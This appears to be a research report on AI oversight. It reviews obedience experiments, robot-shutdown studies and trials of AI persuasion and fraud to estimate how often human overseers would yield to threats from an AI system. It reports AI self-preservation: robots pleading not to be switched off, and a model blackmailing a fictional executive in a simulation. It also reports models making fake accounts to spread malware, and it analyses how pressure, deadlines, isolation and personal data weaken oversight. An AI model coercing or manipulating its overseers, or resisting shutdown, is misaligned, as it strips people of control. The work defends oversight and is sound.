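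The nurses resembled overseers in that they were professionals with the authority to refuse, they had a written limit in front of them, and somebody else would have suffered from a wrong decision. Dr Smith made no threat, but the nurses said afterwards that doctors became seriously annoyed when a nurse refused a telephone order, so fear of refusing can come from past experience. About half of the nurses who obeyed had noticed that the dose was too high, but they trusted the doctor's expertise and assumed it must be safe. The other half had not noticed, so their problem was a failure to check rather than a fear of refusing.

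In 1977 Rank and Jacobson reported a similar experiment with a completely different result. Only two of their 18 nurses were prepared to give an overdose:

| | Hofling, 1966 | Rank and Jacobson, 1977 |
|---|---|---|
| Caller | A doctor unknown to the nurses | The name of a real doctor whom the nurses knew |
| Drug | Invented for the study | Valium, which the nurses knew |
| Colleagues | The trial ended if the nurse began to contact one | The nurse could consult them freely |
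| Nurses ready to give the overdose | 21 of 22 (95%) | 2 of 18 (11%) |

Teachers sometimes present this as proof that consultation works. A page by JoVE, a publisher of scientific and teaching videos, says that being able to discuss decisions with others reduced compliance. It may well have, but Rank and Jacobson also changed the caller and the drug, and the experiments took place about a decade apart.

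The drug's familiarity could explain the whole difference. Nurses who know the usual dose of Valium are more likely to notice an overdose, which half of Hofling's obedient nurses failed to do. They can also judge the danger themselves instead of trusting the doctor. The effect of the doctor's name is harder to guess. A real doctor has more authority than a stranger, but a nurse who knows him can ring him back, or may know that he would never order such a dose. Hofling's experiment could not show what effect a colleague's advice would have had, because the observer would have ended the trial as soon as a nurse sought it.

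A later simulation suggests that the presence of colleagues is not enough to stop people from following a false order. Simply Psychology describes a 2020 study by Delaloye and colleagues in which 48 hospital teams treated a simulated emergency in a child, and an actor playing a senior doctor ordered the wrong drug. Half of the teams followed the order. Teams were more likely to do so when their members challenged one another poorly and when the actor behaved more hierarchically. Colleagues may therefore protect an overseer only if they feel free to object.

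## Laboratory experiments on authority, allies and time pressure

Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments help explain when colleagues make it easier to refuse a harmful order. In 1961 and 1962, mostly at Yale University, Milgram put 780 people through 23 versions of the same situation. Across versions, the share who obeyed to the end ranged from almost nobody to almost everybody.

### A supposed study of memory

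Each participant believed he was helping with research on punishment and learning. He played the "teacher", and an actor played the "learner", whom the experimenter had strapped into a chair in the next room. Whenever the learner gave a wrong answer, the teacher had to press the next switch on a shock machine, whose 30 switches were labelled from 15 to 450 volts. The shocks were fake. In the standard version, the learner mentioned a heart condition, demanded at 150 volts to be let out, later screamed, and finally fell silent. If the teacher hesitated, the experimenter used up to four set phrases, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on". Of 40 participants, 26 (65%) continued to 450 volts.

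Milgram stresses in *Obedience to Authority* (1974) that participants obeyed the experimenter "in the absence of threat of any sort". In the inequality for yielding, L was therefore close to zero, while C was the risk of seriously injuring a stranger. A participant who weighed only L and C would have refused. The experiments thus show how far people will go without a threat, but not how much a threat would add.

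### Distance, allies and divided authority

Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, checked Milgram's results against his original data sheets. These versions matter most for oversight:

| Version | Obeyed to the end | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, with the experimenter in the room | 26 of 40 | 65% |
| Experimenter gives orders by telephone | 9 of 40 | 22.5% |
| Experimenter leaves recorded orders | 15 of 40 | 37.5% |
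| Two fellow teachers refuse | 4 of 40 | 10% |
| Two fellow teachers urge obedience | 29 of 40 | 72.5% |
| A fellow teacher presses the switches | 37 of 40 | 92.5% |
| Two experimenters disagree | 0 or 4 of 20 | 0% or 20% |
| Participant chooses the shock level | 1 of 40 | 2.5% |

In Milgram's experiments, obedience fell by almost two-thirds when the experimenter left the room and gave his orders by telephone. Some participants only pretended to obey. They kept using the weakest shock while assuring the experimenter that they were raising the voltage. Milgram thought they found this easier than openly defying the experimenter. When participants refused in related trials, the experimenter came back into the room and could often get them to resume.

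Distance did not protect Hofling's nurses, who also took their orders by telephone. But the nurses had to keep working in the same hierarchy afterwards, while Milgram's participants could expect never to see the experimenter again. An overseer who works with the same AI system every day is closer to the nurses in this respect. Distance also did little to protect participants who trusted the experimenter's knowledge. One man, whom Milgram calls Mr. Gino, telephoned the experimenter when the learner went silent, accepted his assurance that the shocks did no permanent damage, and continued to 450 volts. He explained afterwards that the people at Yale "know more than I do".

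Refusal by other people had a larger effect. In this version, three teachers shared the work, and two of them were actors. One actor quit at 150 volts and the other at 210, and the experimenter could not get either to return. Of the 40 real participants, 36 then refused as well. Milgram suggested that the actors gave participants the idea of refusing and showed them that it had little consequence. Most of those who refused denied that the actors' example had been decisive, so a survey of overseers might well underestimate how much they depend on their colleagues.

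This result calls for some caution because it comes from a single group of 40 participants. *Obedience to Authority*, a teaching text by Uzelac and Yang that shares its title with Milgram's book, reports that when Jerry Burger partly repeated the experiment in 2009, participants who saw one actor refuse obeyed as often as those who saw no one refuse. One ally may be too few to reduce obedience, or the results may differ because Burger stopped his sessions at 150 volts, while Milgram's second actor did not refuse until 210.

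Allies of the experimenter made much less difference. When two fellow teachers urged the participant on, obedience rose only from 65% to 72.5%, which could easily be due to chance. This is mildly reassuring about false endorsements like the invented reviewer in the AISI incident. However, most of Milgram's participants obeyed even without this urging, which left little room for an increase.

Obedience was highest among participants who read out the questions while somebody else pressed the switches, with only three of 40 refusing to continue. A two-person rule could have the same effect if one overseer did a preliminary check and another gave final approval, because each could regard the decision as the other's. Requiring both people to judge the whole action should reduce this risk.

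In another version, two experimenters gave the orders together until the learner protested at 150 volts. Then one said to stop and the other said to go on. Of 20 participants, 18 stopped at that moment, one had already stopped, and one gave a single further shock. Haslam and colleagues count four of 20 as obedient because they use a second part of the experiment, reasoning that the first part ended at 150 volts. By either count, obedience was far below 65%. The learner's own pleas never had such a sudden effect. A manager who says "stop" may therefore help an overseer resist pressure from an AI system more than vivid information about who would get hurt.

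Haslam and colleagues also combined 21 of the versions, with 740 participants, of whom 43.6% obeyed to the end. They estimated the separate effect of each feature on the odds of obedience, meaning the number of people who obeyed divided by the number who did not. Their coefficients imply the following:

- refusing peers multiplied the odds by about 0.08 (e^−2.49);
- disagreement between experimenters multiplied them by about 0.13 (e^−2.01);
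- an absent experimenter multiplied them by about 0.32 (e^−1.14).

The first two figures each come from one small group, so it is uncertain which factor matters more. Leaving out explicit orders had the largest effect (about 0.06), and people rarely went to 450 volts unless someone kept telling them to.

### Refusing without a clash

In the standard version of Milgram's experiment, a participant who wanted to stop had to tell the experimenter so to his face. A 2024 reanalysis by the philosopher Raphaël Künstler separated the conditions that required such a clash from those that did not. On average, 54.61% of participants completed the experiment where stopping meant a direct clash, and 11.25% where it did not (reported in Grzyb and Dolinski, 2025, *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*). Milgram had noticed that participants dreaded seeming arrogant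 or rude. A wish to avoid confrontation would also explain why some participants secretly gave weak shocks, since they did not want to hurt the learner but would rather lie than argue.

The gap of 43 percentage points probably exaggerates the effect of confrontation, because Künstler compared conditions that Milgram had designed for other purposes and that differ in more than one way. For example, participants who chose the shock level themselves could stop without a clash, but they also weren't being ordered to continue. Their behavior therefore doesn't show what people do when they are given orders that are easy to refuse.

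An organisation can easily let overseers refuse an AI system's requests without confronting it. An overseer who has to type a refusal into a chat window and then answer the system's objections is in much the same position as Milgram's standard participant. Refusing would be easier if requests lapsed unless someone approved them, and if the system could not demand a reason or find out who had refused. A shutdown control that works without any exchange with the system would at least spare the overseer an argument.

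### Recent experiments in Poland

Milgram ran the versions of his experiment one after another, so differences in timing or staff could account for part of what he found. Dolinski and Grzyb dealt with this problem in 2024 by randomly assigning 160 people to four groups of 40, one for each combination of where the experimenter sat (in the participant's room or elsewhere) and where the learner sat (likewise). For ethical reasons, every session ended at the tenth switch, marked 150 volts.

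Medical Xpress' *Authority's physical proximity means greater obedience* (2024) reports that 69 of 80 people obeyed every order when the experimenter was in the room, compared with 59 of 80 when he was elsewhere. When the learner was in the room, 57 of 80 obeyed, compared with 70 of 80 when he was not. The two pairs should have the same total but differ by one, so one of the counts is slightly off. On a standard test, the effect of the experimenter's presence is barely statistically significant (p = .048), while the effect of the learner's presence is clearer (p = .011).

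The experimenter's absence lowered obedience by about 12 percentage points in this study and by more than 42 in Milgram's telephone version. The early finish probably explains part of the difference, since someone who would have refused at 200 volts counts as obedient in a session that ends at 150. But the smaller drop is a reason not to assume that overseers will find an AI system easy to resist because it is not in the room.

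The 2025 experiment tested whether participants would obey less if they felt responsible for the learner. Grzyb and Dolinski point out that Milgram's "teachers" never taught anything and were in effect examiners. In their version, 40 people spent about eight minutes teaching the learner pairs of syllables before testing him, while another 40 only tested him. Among the examiners, 90% went to 150 volts, compared with 77.5% of the teachers. The difference was not statistically significant (p = .13). The confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.73 to 9.32, which is compatible with a large effect, no effect, or a small effect in the opposite direction.

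Grzyb and Dolinski nevertheless write that a few minutes of teaching "tremendously influenced" what people did, a much stronger claim than these numbers support. Their better evidence is that the experimenter had to prompt the teachers more often (a median of 0.5 times compared with 0, p = .025). Many overseers are like the examiners in that they check outputs and never meet the people a decision affects. Closer contact would plausibly make them more reluctant to approve something harmful, but this experiment does not establish that.

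### Why people obeyed

Milgram thought that people who obey enter an "agentic state", in which they see themselves as instruments of somebody else's will and hand over responsibility for the result. His team interviewed 91 participants after their sessions, and an analysis of the recordings described by the British Psychological Society found that just under 60% of those who had obeyed said at least once that they had been following instructions. The importance participants placed on who gave an order also supports Milgram's view. When the learner demanded more shocks and the experimenter forbade them, all 20 participants stopped.

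Other evidence suggests that people do not hand over responsibility so completely. When Milgram asked participants to divide the blame for the learner's suffering, those who had obeyed assigned only slightly more to the experimenter than to themselves. The University of Regensburg's *Kill the bugs or defy the experimenter* (2023) reports that people who had followed orders to kill insects, or believed they had, also accepted responsibility for the deaths.

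Critics also point out that the last of the four phrases, the only one that was plainly an order, always failed. When an engineer whom Milgram calls Mr. Rensaleer was told that he had no other choice, he replied, "I do have a choice." Grzyb and Dolinski, who defend the agentic state, answer that even a polite request from an authority can feel like a command. They add that the last phrase contradicted an explicit promise that participants could leave whenever they liked.

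The psychologists Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam (not the Haslam of *Meta-Milgram*) instead propose "engaged followership", the view that participants continued because they identified with the experimenter and believed in the science. In one of their experiments, appeals to the scientific value of an unpleasant online task kept people going, while orders did not. They also found more obedience in the versions of Milgram's experiment where outside raters expected participants to identify with the experimenter.

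Grzyb and Dolinski object that the online task harmed nobody, and that the raters expected participants in the standard version to identify more with the learner, yet most of those participants obeyed. In another of their own experiments, people were just as obedient when they believed it was a commercial marketing test. PsyPost's *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments* (2026) describes a new study of Milgram's recordings. The widespread rule-breaking it found is also hard to reconcile with engaged followership, because people who cared about the science had every reason to run the memory test properly.

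Künstler and Nestar Russell, a historian of the experiments, favour the explanation that participants obeyed because they feared confrontation. This explanation has the advantage of predicting which versions of the experiment produced refusals, but its main support still comes from sorting the conditions after the results were known. Dolinski and Grzyb combine parts of several explanations, describing participants as caught between two things they wanted to avoid, hurting the learner and letting the experimenter down.

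These explanations can all be true of different people, or of one person at different moments, and each implies a different weakness in oversight. An overseer who thinks the company or the system bears the responsibility needs to hear clearly that they are responsible for the decision. One who believes strongly in the project may need a colleague who does not. Fear of a clash is the explanation closest to intimidation and the easiest to address by design, so it is a sensible place to start even while the dispute continues.

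### Doubts about Milgram's data

Some participants may have obeyed because they did not believe in the shocks. In 1968 Martin Orne and Charles Holland argued that people would assume Yale would never let anyone be seriously harmed. Milgram replied that 80.1% of participants later said they had fully believed the shocks were real or thought they probably were. But in the interviews, 72% of those who had obeyed said at some point that the learner had not really been harmed. PsyPost's *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments casts doubts on his claims* describes a reanalysis by Gina Perry and colleagues, who conclude that people made commonsense judgements about whether the set-up was real and acted on them.

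Russell (2024), in *Stanley Milgram's Obedience Studies*, defends the experiments on this point. Participants who suspected a trick could not be certain, because they could not see the learner. Those who went on were risking someone else's safety on a hunch, and some equally suspicious participants refused to. This reply is persuasive, and it makes the experiments more relevant to oversight, because an overseer under pressure can easily tell themselves that the company would never have deployed a system able to do real damage, or that it must all be a test.

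The lack of a fixed procedure is a more serious problem. Archive recordings show the experimenter repeating his phrases, inventing new ones and, with one woman, insisting 26 times that she continue. He departed from the script more as the programme went on, which makes it hard to compare early versions with late ones. But these departures cannot explain why obedience was low when he gave orders by telephone. That version was the eighteenth that Milgram ran, so any growing insistence should have raised obedience.

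Russell also shows that Milgram adjusted the procedure during pilot studies to get a high rate of obedience. In one pilot, participants could neither see nor hear the learner, and nearly everyone gave the maximum shock. Milgram then added some protests from the learner so that the rate would leave room for variation. The 65% obedience rate is therefore partly a product of the design and is not a sound estimate of how many overseers would give in. The differences between versions of the experiment are more informative than the rate in any one version.

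### Deadlines

Milgram's experimenter was insistent but set no deadline. Other laboratories have studied time pressure by itself, and its clearest effect is that people answer faster but make more mistakes. Richard Heitz's review *The speed-accuracy tradeoff* (2014) covers more than a century of experiments in which researchers hurried people by instruction, by rewarding fast answers or by cutting off responses after a set time. Most of the tasks are simple judgements that take about a second, so the results indicate the direction of the effect on an overseer reading a log but not its size.

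Hurry can also stop people from noticing they have a decision to make. In *From Jerusalem to Jericho* (1973), John Darley and Daniel Batson sent 40 theology students to another building to give a short talk. They told some students they were already late, some to go straight over, and some that they had a few minutes to spare. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning. Of the students with time to spare, 63% offered some help, compared with 45% of those told to go straight over and 10% of those told they were late.

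Some of the students who hurried past apparently did not realize that the man might need help. Others did realize it and arrived upset, torn between him and the people waiting for the talk. The nurses who obeyed in Hofling's study divided in a similar way. The percentages are rough because there were so few students, but the drop is large.

Time pressure does not reliably change what people want to do. In a 2012 study, groups of four strangers chose how much money to put into a common pot, and people gave more when they had to decide quickly. A *Registered Replication Report* by Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2017) combined new runs of this experiment from 21 laboratories. Participants had to decide either within ten seconds or after waiting at least ten seconds. When the analysis included all participants, average contributions in the two groups differed by less than half a percentage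 point.

The researchers found an effect of about ten points only after they excluded people who had missed their time limit, probably because people who decide fast are more generous to begin with. An organisation could make the same mistake if it studied only the approvals its overseers made on time.

None of these experiments combined a deadline with a threat. Together they suggest that a deadline harms oversight mainly by preventing the overseer from checking, and that it is less likely to turn a firm refusal into consent. A deadline can also have little effect when nothing enforces it. In the 21 laboratories, about two-thirds of the people given ten seconds to decide took longer. An overseer can also take longer if a request counts as refused when its time runs out.

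## Experiments in which a machine applies the pressure

No published experiment appears to have put a person in charge of an AI system and then had the system threaten that person. Any estimate of how often overseers would yield to such a threat therefore rests on indirect evidence. In the closest experiments, people took orders from a robot, had to switch off a robot that objected, or dealt with a language model that tried to persuade or defraud them.

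### Why the direct test is missing

Ethics is probably the main reason few experiments test realistic threats from a machine. A realistic threat would have to frighten participants, and researchers who let AI systems talk to the public usually take care to prevent that. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026), for example, the AI agents had instructions not to threaten, deceive or manipulate participants, or even tell them aggressively that they would regret their choices.

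The closest large study is Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Some discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with Gemini 3 Pro, which secretly argued for one side, while others read information cards. Participants then chose whether to act on their views, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus.

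In some conversations, the researchers told the model to use manipulative techniques, including false urgency and appeals to fear and guilt. In the policy discussions, 30.3% of its replies contained at least one such technique, compared with 8.8% when it had only a hidden goal. The extra manipulation did not change significantly more minds about policy. Appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less change in people's beliefs and behavior.

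This does not show that fear fails, because the model may have turned to fear when a participant was already resisting, and the researchers did not correct these correlations for how many they tested. More importantly, the model used fear to warn participants about the effects of a policy, but attached no penalty to disagreement. Akbulut and colleagues treat coercion as a separate subject.

Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues (2026) found in *When LLMs Manipulate* that pressure worked. They showed 120 people AI-written messages and scored their responses from 0 to 1 on an index that combines compliance, trust and emotional reactions. Participants scored 0.58 after appeals to authority, 0.53 after messages that used fear, scarcity or time pressure, and 0.22 after neutral ones. Because the index measures more than compliance, a score of 0.53 does not mean that 53% of people complied. The paper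 also reports an effect size of 0.41, about twice the 0.19 implied by its test statistic.

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) used coercive messages from real companion apps that try to stop users from ending a conversation. Participants only imagined using such an app, then said whether they would leave it or criticise it to others. These questions measure resentment but not obedience.

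*Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction* (Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi, 2024) describes a 2021 study by Saunderson and Nejat in which a robot tried to change people's answers in memory and attention tasks. The robot was more convincing as an equal than as a superior with some power to punish, because that power put people off. This fits the result on fear in the DeepMind study, but participants in both studies could refuse without losing much. People may resent and defy a small penalty but give in to one that would end their career.

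A mild version of the missing experiment seems feasible. Researchers could pay people to review an AI system's requests and let the system threaten to cut part of their bonus. That would at least measure how people respond when a machine threatens them with a small loss.

### Robots that give orders

Milgram's procedure can produce obedience when a robot gives the orders. In Grzyb, Maj and Doliński's *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm* (2023), 20 people took orders from a humanoid robot and 20 from a professor. In each group, 18 people (90%) pressed all ten switches, the maximum in this and other recent Polish versions. Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to* reports that both people who defied the robot stopped at the eighth switch, while those who defied the professor stopped at the seventh and ninth.

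The matching rates do not show that a robot has as much authority as a professor. With groups this small, the true rates could differ by about 20 percentage points in either direction. Nearly everyone also obeys in these shortened sessions, so a difference in authority would be hard to detect.

A later experiment by some of the same researchers used a boring task instead of a cruel one. *Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance* (Maj, Grzyb and colleagues, 2025) found that 63% of participants obeyed a robot supervisor and 75% obeyed a human one. According to SWPS University, where the researchers work, participants had to change file extensions, and the supervisor urged them to continue if they paused for more than ten seconds. They changed an average of 224 files under the robot and 355 under the human.

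The university's account gives no sample size, so the 12-point gap is hard to judge. A difference of that size would be statistically significant only with more than 110 people in each group. The large drop in output is more convincing evidence that people took the robot less seriously, because many who formally obeyed it also worked slowly.

Both robots were physically in the room with the participant, and neither experiment tested the same orders as text on a screen. A robot's physical presence could add a good deal of pressure, because the participant has to refuse in front of something with a face and the robot can react at once to a pause. Obedience also fell when Milgram's experimenter gave his orders by telephone instead of in person. Text alone should make refusal easier, since an overseer can close a chat window or leave a message unanswered.

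However, some of the robot's authority probably came from the university that had put it there. An AI system at work has similar backing, because the overseer's employer chose it and expects people to cooperate with it. Trust in a machine's competence can also be strong. Science in Poland mentions evacuation research in which most people followed a robot towards a dark room with no visible exit.

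The participants had agreed to follow instructions and the robot was in charge of them, whereas an overseer is in charge of the machine. Studies in which people can switch the machine off come closest to an overseer's position.

### Switching off a robot that objects

In 2007 Christoph Bartneck and colleagues asked people to play a game with a robot called iCat and then switch it off, which would supposedly erase its memory and personality. Participants hesitated almost three times as long if the robot had been intelligent and agreeable during the game, but all of them switched it off, as Őrsi and colleagues point out. IEEE Spectrum's *Good News* nevertheless presents the study as evidence that most people find it very difficult to switch off a robot, especially one that begs.

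Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants*, tested whether a robot's objection to being switched off makes people less likely to do it. Their 85 participants, nearly all students, spent about ten minutes with a small humanoid robot called Nao. A voice over a loudspeaker then told them they could switch it off if they liked. The robot begged 43 of them not to and said it was scared, and 13 of these people left it on, compared with one of the 42 whose robot stayed silent.

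Participants who switched the robot off took 10 seconds on average if it had objected and 4.7 seconds if it had not. They took longest, 14.4 seconds, when a previously businesslike robot made an emotional appeal, compared with 6.2 seconds when a chatty robot did. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that the businesslike robot's appeal clashed with the impression people had formed of it. This is relevant to oversight because most AI systems at work are businesslike, so a personal message from one would be surprising.

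The participants in 2018 were free to leave the robot on, so those who did were not disobeying anyone. Őrsi and colleagues removed this ambiguity by telling all 106 of their participants beforehand to switch the robot off at the end. It then asked them not to, because it was afraid of the dark. Some participants had supervised the robot during the task, some had worked with it as equals, and some had only talked to it:

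| Participants | Switching off was | Robot objected | Left it on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horstmann and colleagues | Optional | No | 1 of 42 (2%) |
| Horstmann and colleagues | Optional | Yes | 13 of 43 (30%) |
| Őrsi and colleagues, supervisors | Required | Yes | 10 of 35 (29%) |
| Őrsi and colleagues, equals | Required | Yes | 13 of 38 (34%) |
| Őrsi and colleagues, conversation only | Required | Yes | 12 of 33 (36%) |

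Being the robot's supervisor did not significantly affect the decision (p = .78), although supervisors who overrode the request did so faster. An explicit instruction from a human also seems to have had little effect, since about a third of people left the robot on in both studies. But the 35 people in the later study include those who told the experimenter they did not know what to do. The experimenter assured them that switching the robot off was safe, and everybody eventually did. For an overseer, asking a colleague is a good response to an unexpected plea if a colleague is available and the shutdown can wait.

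Participants who reported more tension after the robot's request were more likely to leave it on. This is the closest these studies come to a finding about fear, and it suggests that an alarmed overseer might do nothing. This evidence is weak because the researchers asked about tension after the decision, and participants who left the robot on may have felt tense because they had disobeyed an instruction.

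A robot can cause discomfort even without objecting to being turned off. In *It was Tragic* (2025), participants interpreted a robot's standard shutdown movement in a dramatically negative way.

The robots in these experiments pleaded but did not threaten anyone, so participants who pressed the switch had nothing to fear except guilt. Leaving the robot on was also harmless. The figure of about 30% therefore cannot be used to estimate how often people would yield to threats. The experiments do show that a few words from a machine can delay a shutdown, and a delay may be all a system needs if it is already doing damage.

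### How well AI systems persuade

Current language models are better than human experts at changing people's minds in writing. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared the models with ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and elite debaters, four of whom had been world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and earned more if they did well. Relative to a non-political conversation, they moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, while AI systems moved them by about 14.

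Coaching did not close the gap, even though the debaters could practise against the AI system that had beaten them. The AI system normally wrote 294 words per message in less than a second, whereas debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held it to roughly human length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and across all the groups, those who made more claims persuaded more.

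The claims did not have to be true to be effective, and people who heard a larger share of inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had lied. Overseers might be better at noticing inaccurate claims, since they know the work and may be able to check a log. But a long and confident message is hard to verify if they have little time, and limiting how much a system may write would probably remove some of its advantage.

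The effect also appeared in a separate experiment with real money. People could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI system or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for seven years. The AI system raised the average donation by 21 pence, while the canvassers raised it by 7 pence. The sum at stake was small, and many people already want to give to children in need.

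Persuasion also wears off. After five to ten months, the AI systems' effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and their effect on donations was no longer detectable after four and a half months. This does little to protect an overseer, because an approval takes effect long before the persuasion fades.

AI systems can also move people towards choices that are bad for them. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and Liu, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 233 people. In financial decisions, 62.3% of those who talked to an agent with a hidden agenda shifted towards a harmful option, compared with 35.8% of those who talked to a neutral agent. In emotional decisions, such as how to resolve a conflict, the figures were 42.3% and 12.8%. Also giving the agent established psychological tactics did not make it more effective, so the hidden goal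 mattered more than the extra techniques, as in the DeepMind study.

All these studies required people to have the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when the subject has to come up naturally. They gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot for everyday use. With some of them, the chatbot covertly argued against their opinion on a universal basic income whenever a conversation gave it the opportunity. After eight weeks, support for a specific proposal had moved by about 1 percentage point, which is indistinguishable from zero, although a more sensitive scale detected a small effect. A single openly persuasive conversation moved support by 21 points.

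The covert chatbot had few opportunities to bring up the policy. Even after the researchers added a news story and suggested topics to steer people towards economics, 40% of the participants never had a conversation in which it mentioned the policy. An AI system that needs an overseer's approval can make its case in every request, so the result for the open conversation is the more relevant of the two.

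### AI systems compared with human fraudsters

The only trial that directly compares how well an AI system and people use fraudsters' methods is very small. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, studied scams in which criminals befriend someone online before stealing their money. For a week, 22 volunteers exchanged messages with a person and an AI system, believing that both were human. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app, and 46% did so for the AI system, compared with 18% for the human.

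These percentages correspond to ten people and four. Every volunteer dealt with both partners, so the p-value depends on how many complied with both. It could be anywhere from .03 to .18, so the difference may be due to chance. The partners also recommended different apps, and some people may have preferred a productivity app to a puzzle.

The human partners were university recruits with six hours of training, and Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that experienced criminals would probably have done better. Still, the volunteers trusted the AI system more (p = .007) and sent it most of their messages. Several described it as an unusually good listener. It succeeded through warmth and attention, which are almost the opposite of intimidation. Unlike these volunteers, an overseer would also know that the other party is a machine.

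An AI caller has been tested in a trial of telephone fraud, but apparently no trial has compared an AI caller with a human one. In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024), 240 people played a company secretary and received calls from an AI system that tried to get confidential information from them. Of these, 124 (52%) disclosed some. The information was fictitious and nobody could lose a job over it, so participants may have been more careless than they would be at work.

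In that trial, 46 of the first 60 participants (77%) gave information away. The researchers had told them only to behave professionally. The rate fell as later groups received more explicit instructions about what to protect, but not to zero. Clear instructions do not always work, since Hofling's nurses ignored a written dose limit, but they seem to help when people would otherwise be guided only by a general wish to be helpful.

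### From persuasion to coercion

An AI system's skill at persuasion would probably help it make a threat believable. A system that can produce dozens of plausible claims in a few seconds could distort the target's estimates of p_r and p_c, the chances of the penalty after refusing and after complying. No experiment has tested this, but it requires only the ability Hackenburg and colleagues measured.

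The success rates for persuasion do not carry over to coercion. Someone who has been persuaded wants to do what the AI system suggests and has no reason to report the system. A threatened overseer still thinks the action is wrong, and may be angry enough to refuse or report it. Coercion also exposes the system, because a threat has no effect until the target understands it. Persuasion can go unnoticed, as when a system slips an argument for a basic income into a conversation about household budgets.

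A threat can frighten someone even when whoever makes it has no physical presence or legal power. The callers who kept Ruchika Tandon in "digital custody" were never in the room with her and had no legal power over her. A machine on a screen also has no body with which to hurt or restrain anyone, and no legal standing to arrest, sue or dismiss them, which should make some of its threats easy to ignore. But an overseer who would not believe an AI system's threat to arrest them might still believe that it could send a damaging report to their manager, because sending reports may be one of its functions.

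A human blackmailer gets tired and risks being caught with every call, whereas an AI system can repeat a demand at any hour in the same even tone. It is unclear whether repetition would wear overseers down. Velez and colleagues found no clear increase in their chatbot's influence over eight weeks, but most participants saw its arguments only a few times, if at all.

Each attempt by an AI system also costs very little. The canvassers in the donation experiment earned £140 an hour and could talk to only a few people in that time. An AI system can approach many overseers at once, so it could succeed even if nearly all of them refuse. This matters most where any one of several people can approve an action alone.

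Personal data may make the biggest difference. Akbulut and colleagues cite one study in which tailoring arguments to the individual clearly helped an AI system and another in which it helped only a little. An AI system can also use personal data to coerce someone, by threatening to expose it. The model that blackmailed a fictional executive in Anthropic's simulation had found emails about his affair, so it did not need to argue especially well. Experiments in which strangers discuss public policy with a chatbot cannot measure the effect of such knowledge.

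## Estimating how often an overseer would yield

An unprepared overseer working alone would probably yield to between 15% and 50% of serious threats from an AI system. Nobody has measured this rate, so the range is a judgement based on what people did in similar situations and adjusted for the differences.

The estimate covers only how an overseer responds after reading and understanding a threat. It leaves out how often AI systems make threats, which changes with each generation of models. For example, Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* that when Anthropic replayed the attack on the open-source project in AISI's test, newer models began it far less often. Such progress makes pressure on overseers rarer, but it does not make a threatened overseer less likely to yield.

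### Choosing a reference class

A first estimate of how often threatened overseers would yield can come from a reference class, a group of known cases that closely resemble the unknown one. The estimate depends heavily on whether the rate is per person targeted or per person reached. In the mock government scam that Yu and colleagues ran in Chicago, 16.4% of those targeted talked without suspicion or gave information, compared with 52% of those reached. The first rate is lower because it includes 441 people who never spoke to the agent. The rate per person reached is the better starting point for overseers, because their job requires them to read what the AI system sends.

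The estimate also depends on what counts as yielding. An overseer who yields gives the system something it should not have, so the closest equivalents in Chicago are the people who gave away personal information or part of their Social Security number. Chatting politely with a fraudster does no harm. About one in eight of those targeted had dementia, so overseers of working age should do better. However, the caller did not threaten them, and threats might make people yield more often.

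No single study is close enough to use alone. The table sets the most relevant results from the earlier evidence side by side:

| Situation | Complied, among people reached | Main difference from a threatened overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Mock government call: gave part of a Social Security number | About 15% | No threat, older people |
| Mock government call: gave any personal information | About 38% | No threat, older people |
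| Debt collection scam: lost money after engaging | About a third | Only people who reported a scam |
| Technical support scam: lost money after engaging | About half | Only people who reported a scam |
| Robot objected to being switched off: left on | About 30% | A plea with no penalty |
| Ransomware: paid, third quarter of 2025 | 23% | Organisations with a professional negotiator |
| Unknown doctor ordered an overdose of an unknown drug | 95% | Authority but no explicit threat |
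| Known doctor ordered an overdose of a familiar drug | 11% | Colleagues available |

Apart from the two experiments with nurses, the figures fall between 15% and about 50%, and the range for a lone, unprepared overseer is based on them. One of the nurse experiments found a rate above that range and the other found a rate below it, which suggests that circumstances can make the rate very high or very low, even among professionals who do similar work. The table omits Milgram's 65% because that figure is partly due to the design of his experiment.

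### What should move the estimate

Seven differences between overseers and the people in these studies seem important enough to consider:

| Difference | Likely effect on yielding | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Lowers it, perhaps only a little | Good for email fraud, none for threats |
| Knowing that the source is an AI | Probably lowers it | Weak, from small experiments with robots |
| High stakes for other people | Lowers it if the overseer sees the harm | Weak, since many nurses saw the overdose and went ahead |
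| A real secret | Raises it | Moderate, from ransomware and sextortion |
| A deadline | Raises it, mainly by preventing checks | Good for mistakes, weak for giving in |
| Isolation | Raises it | Moderate, mostly from case reports |
| A skilled model | Raises it | Good for persuasion, none for coercion |

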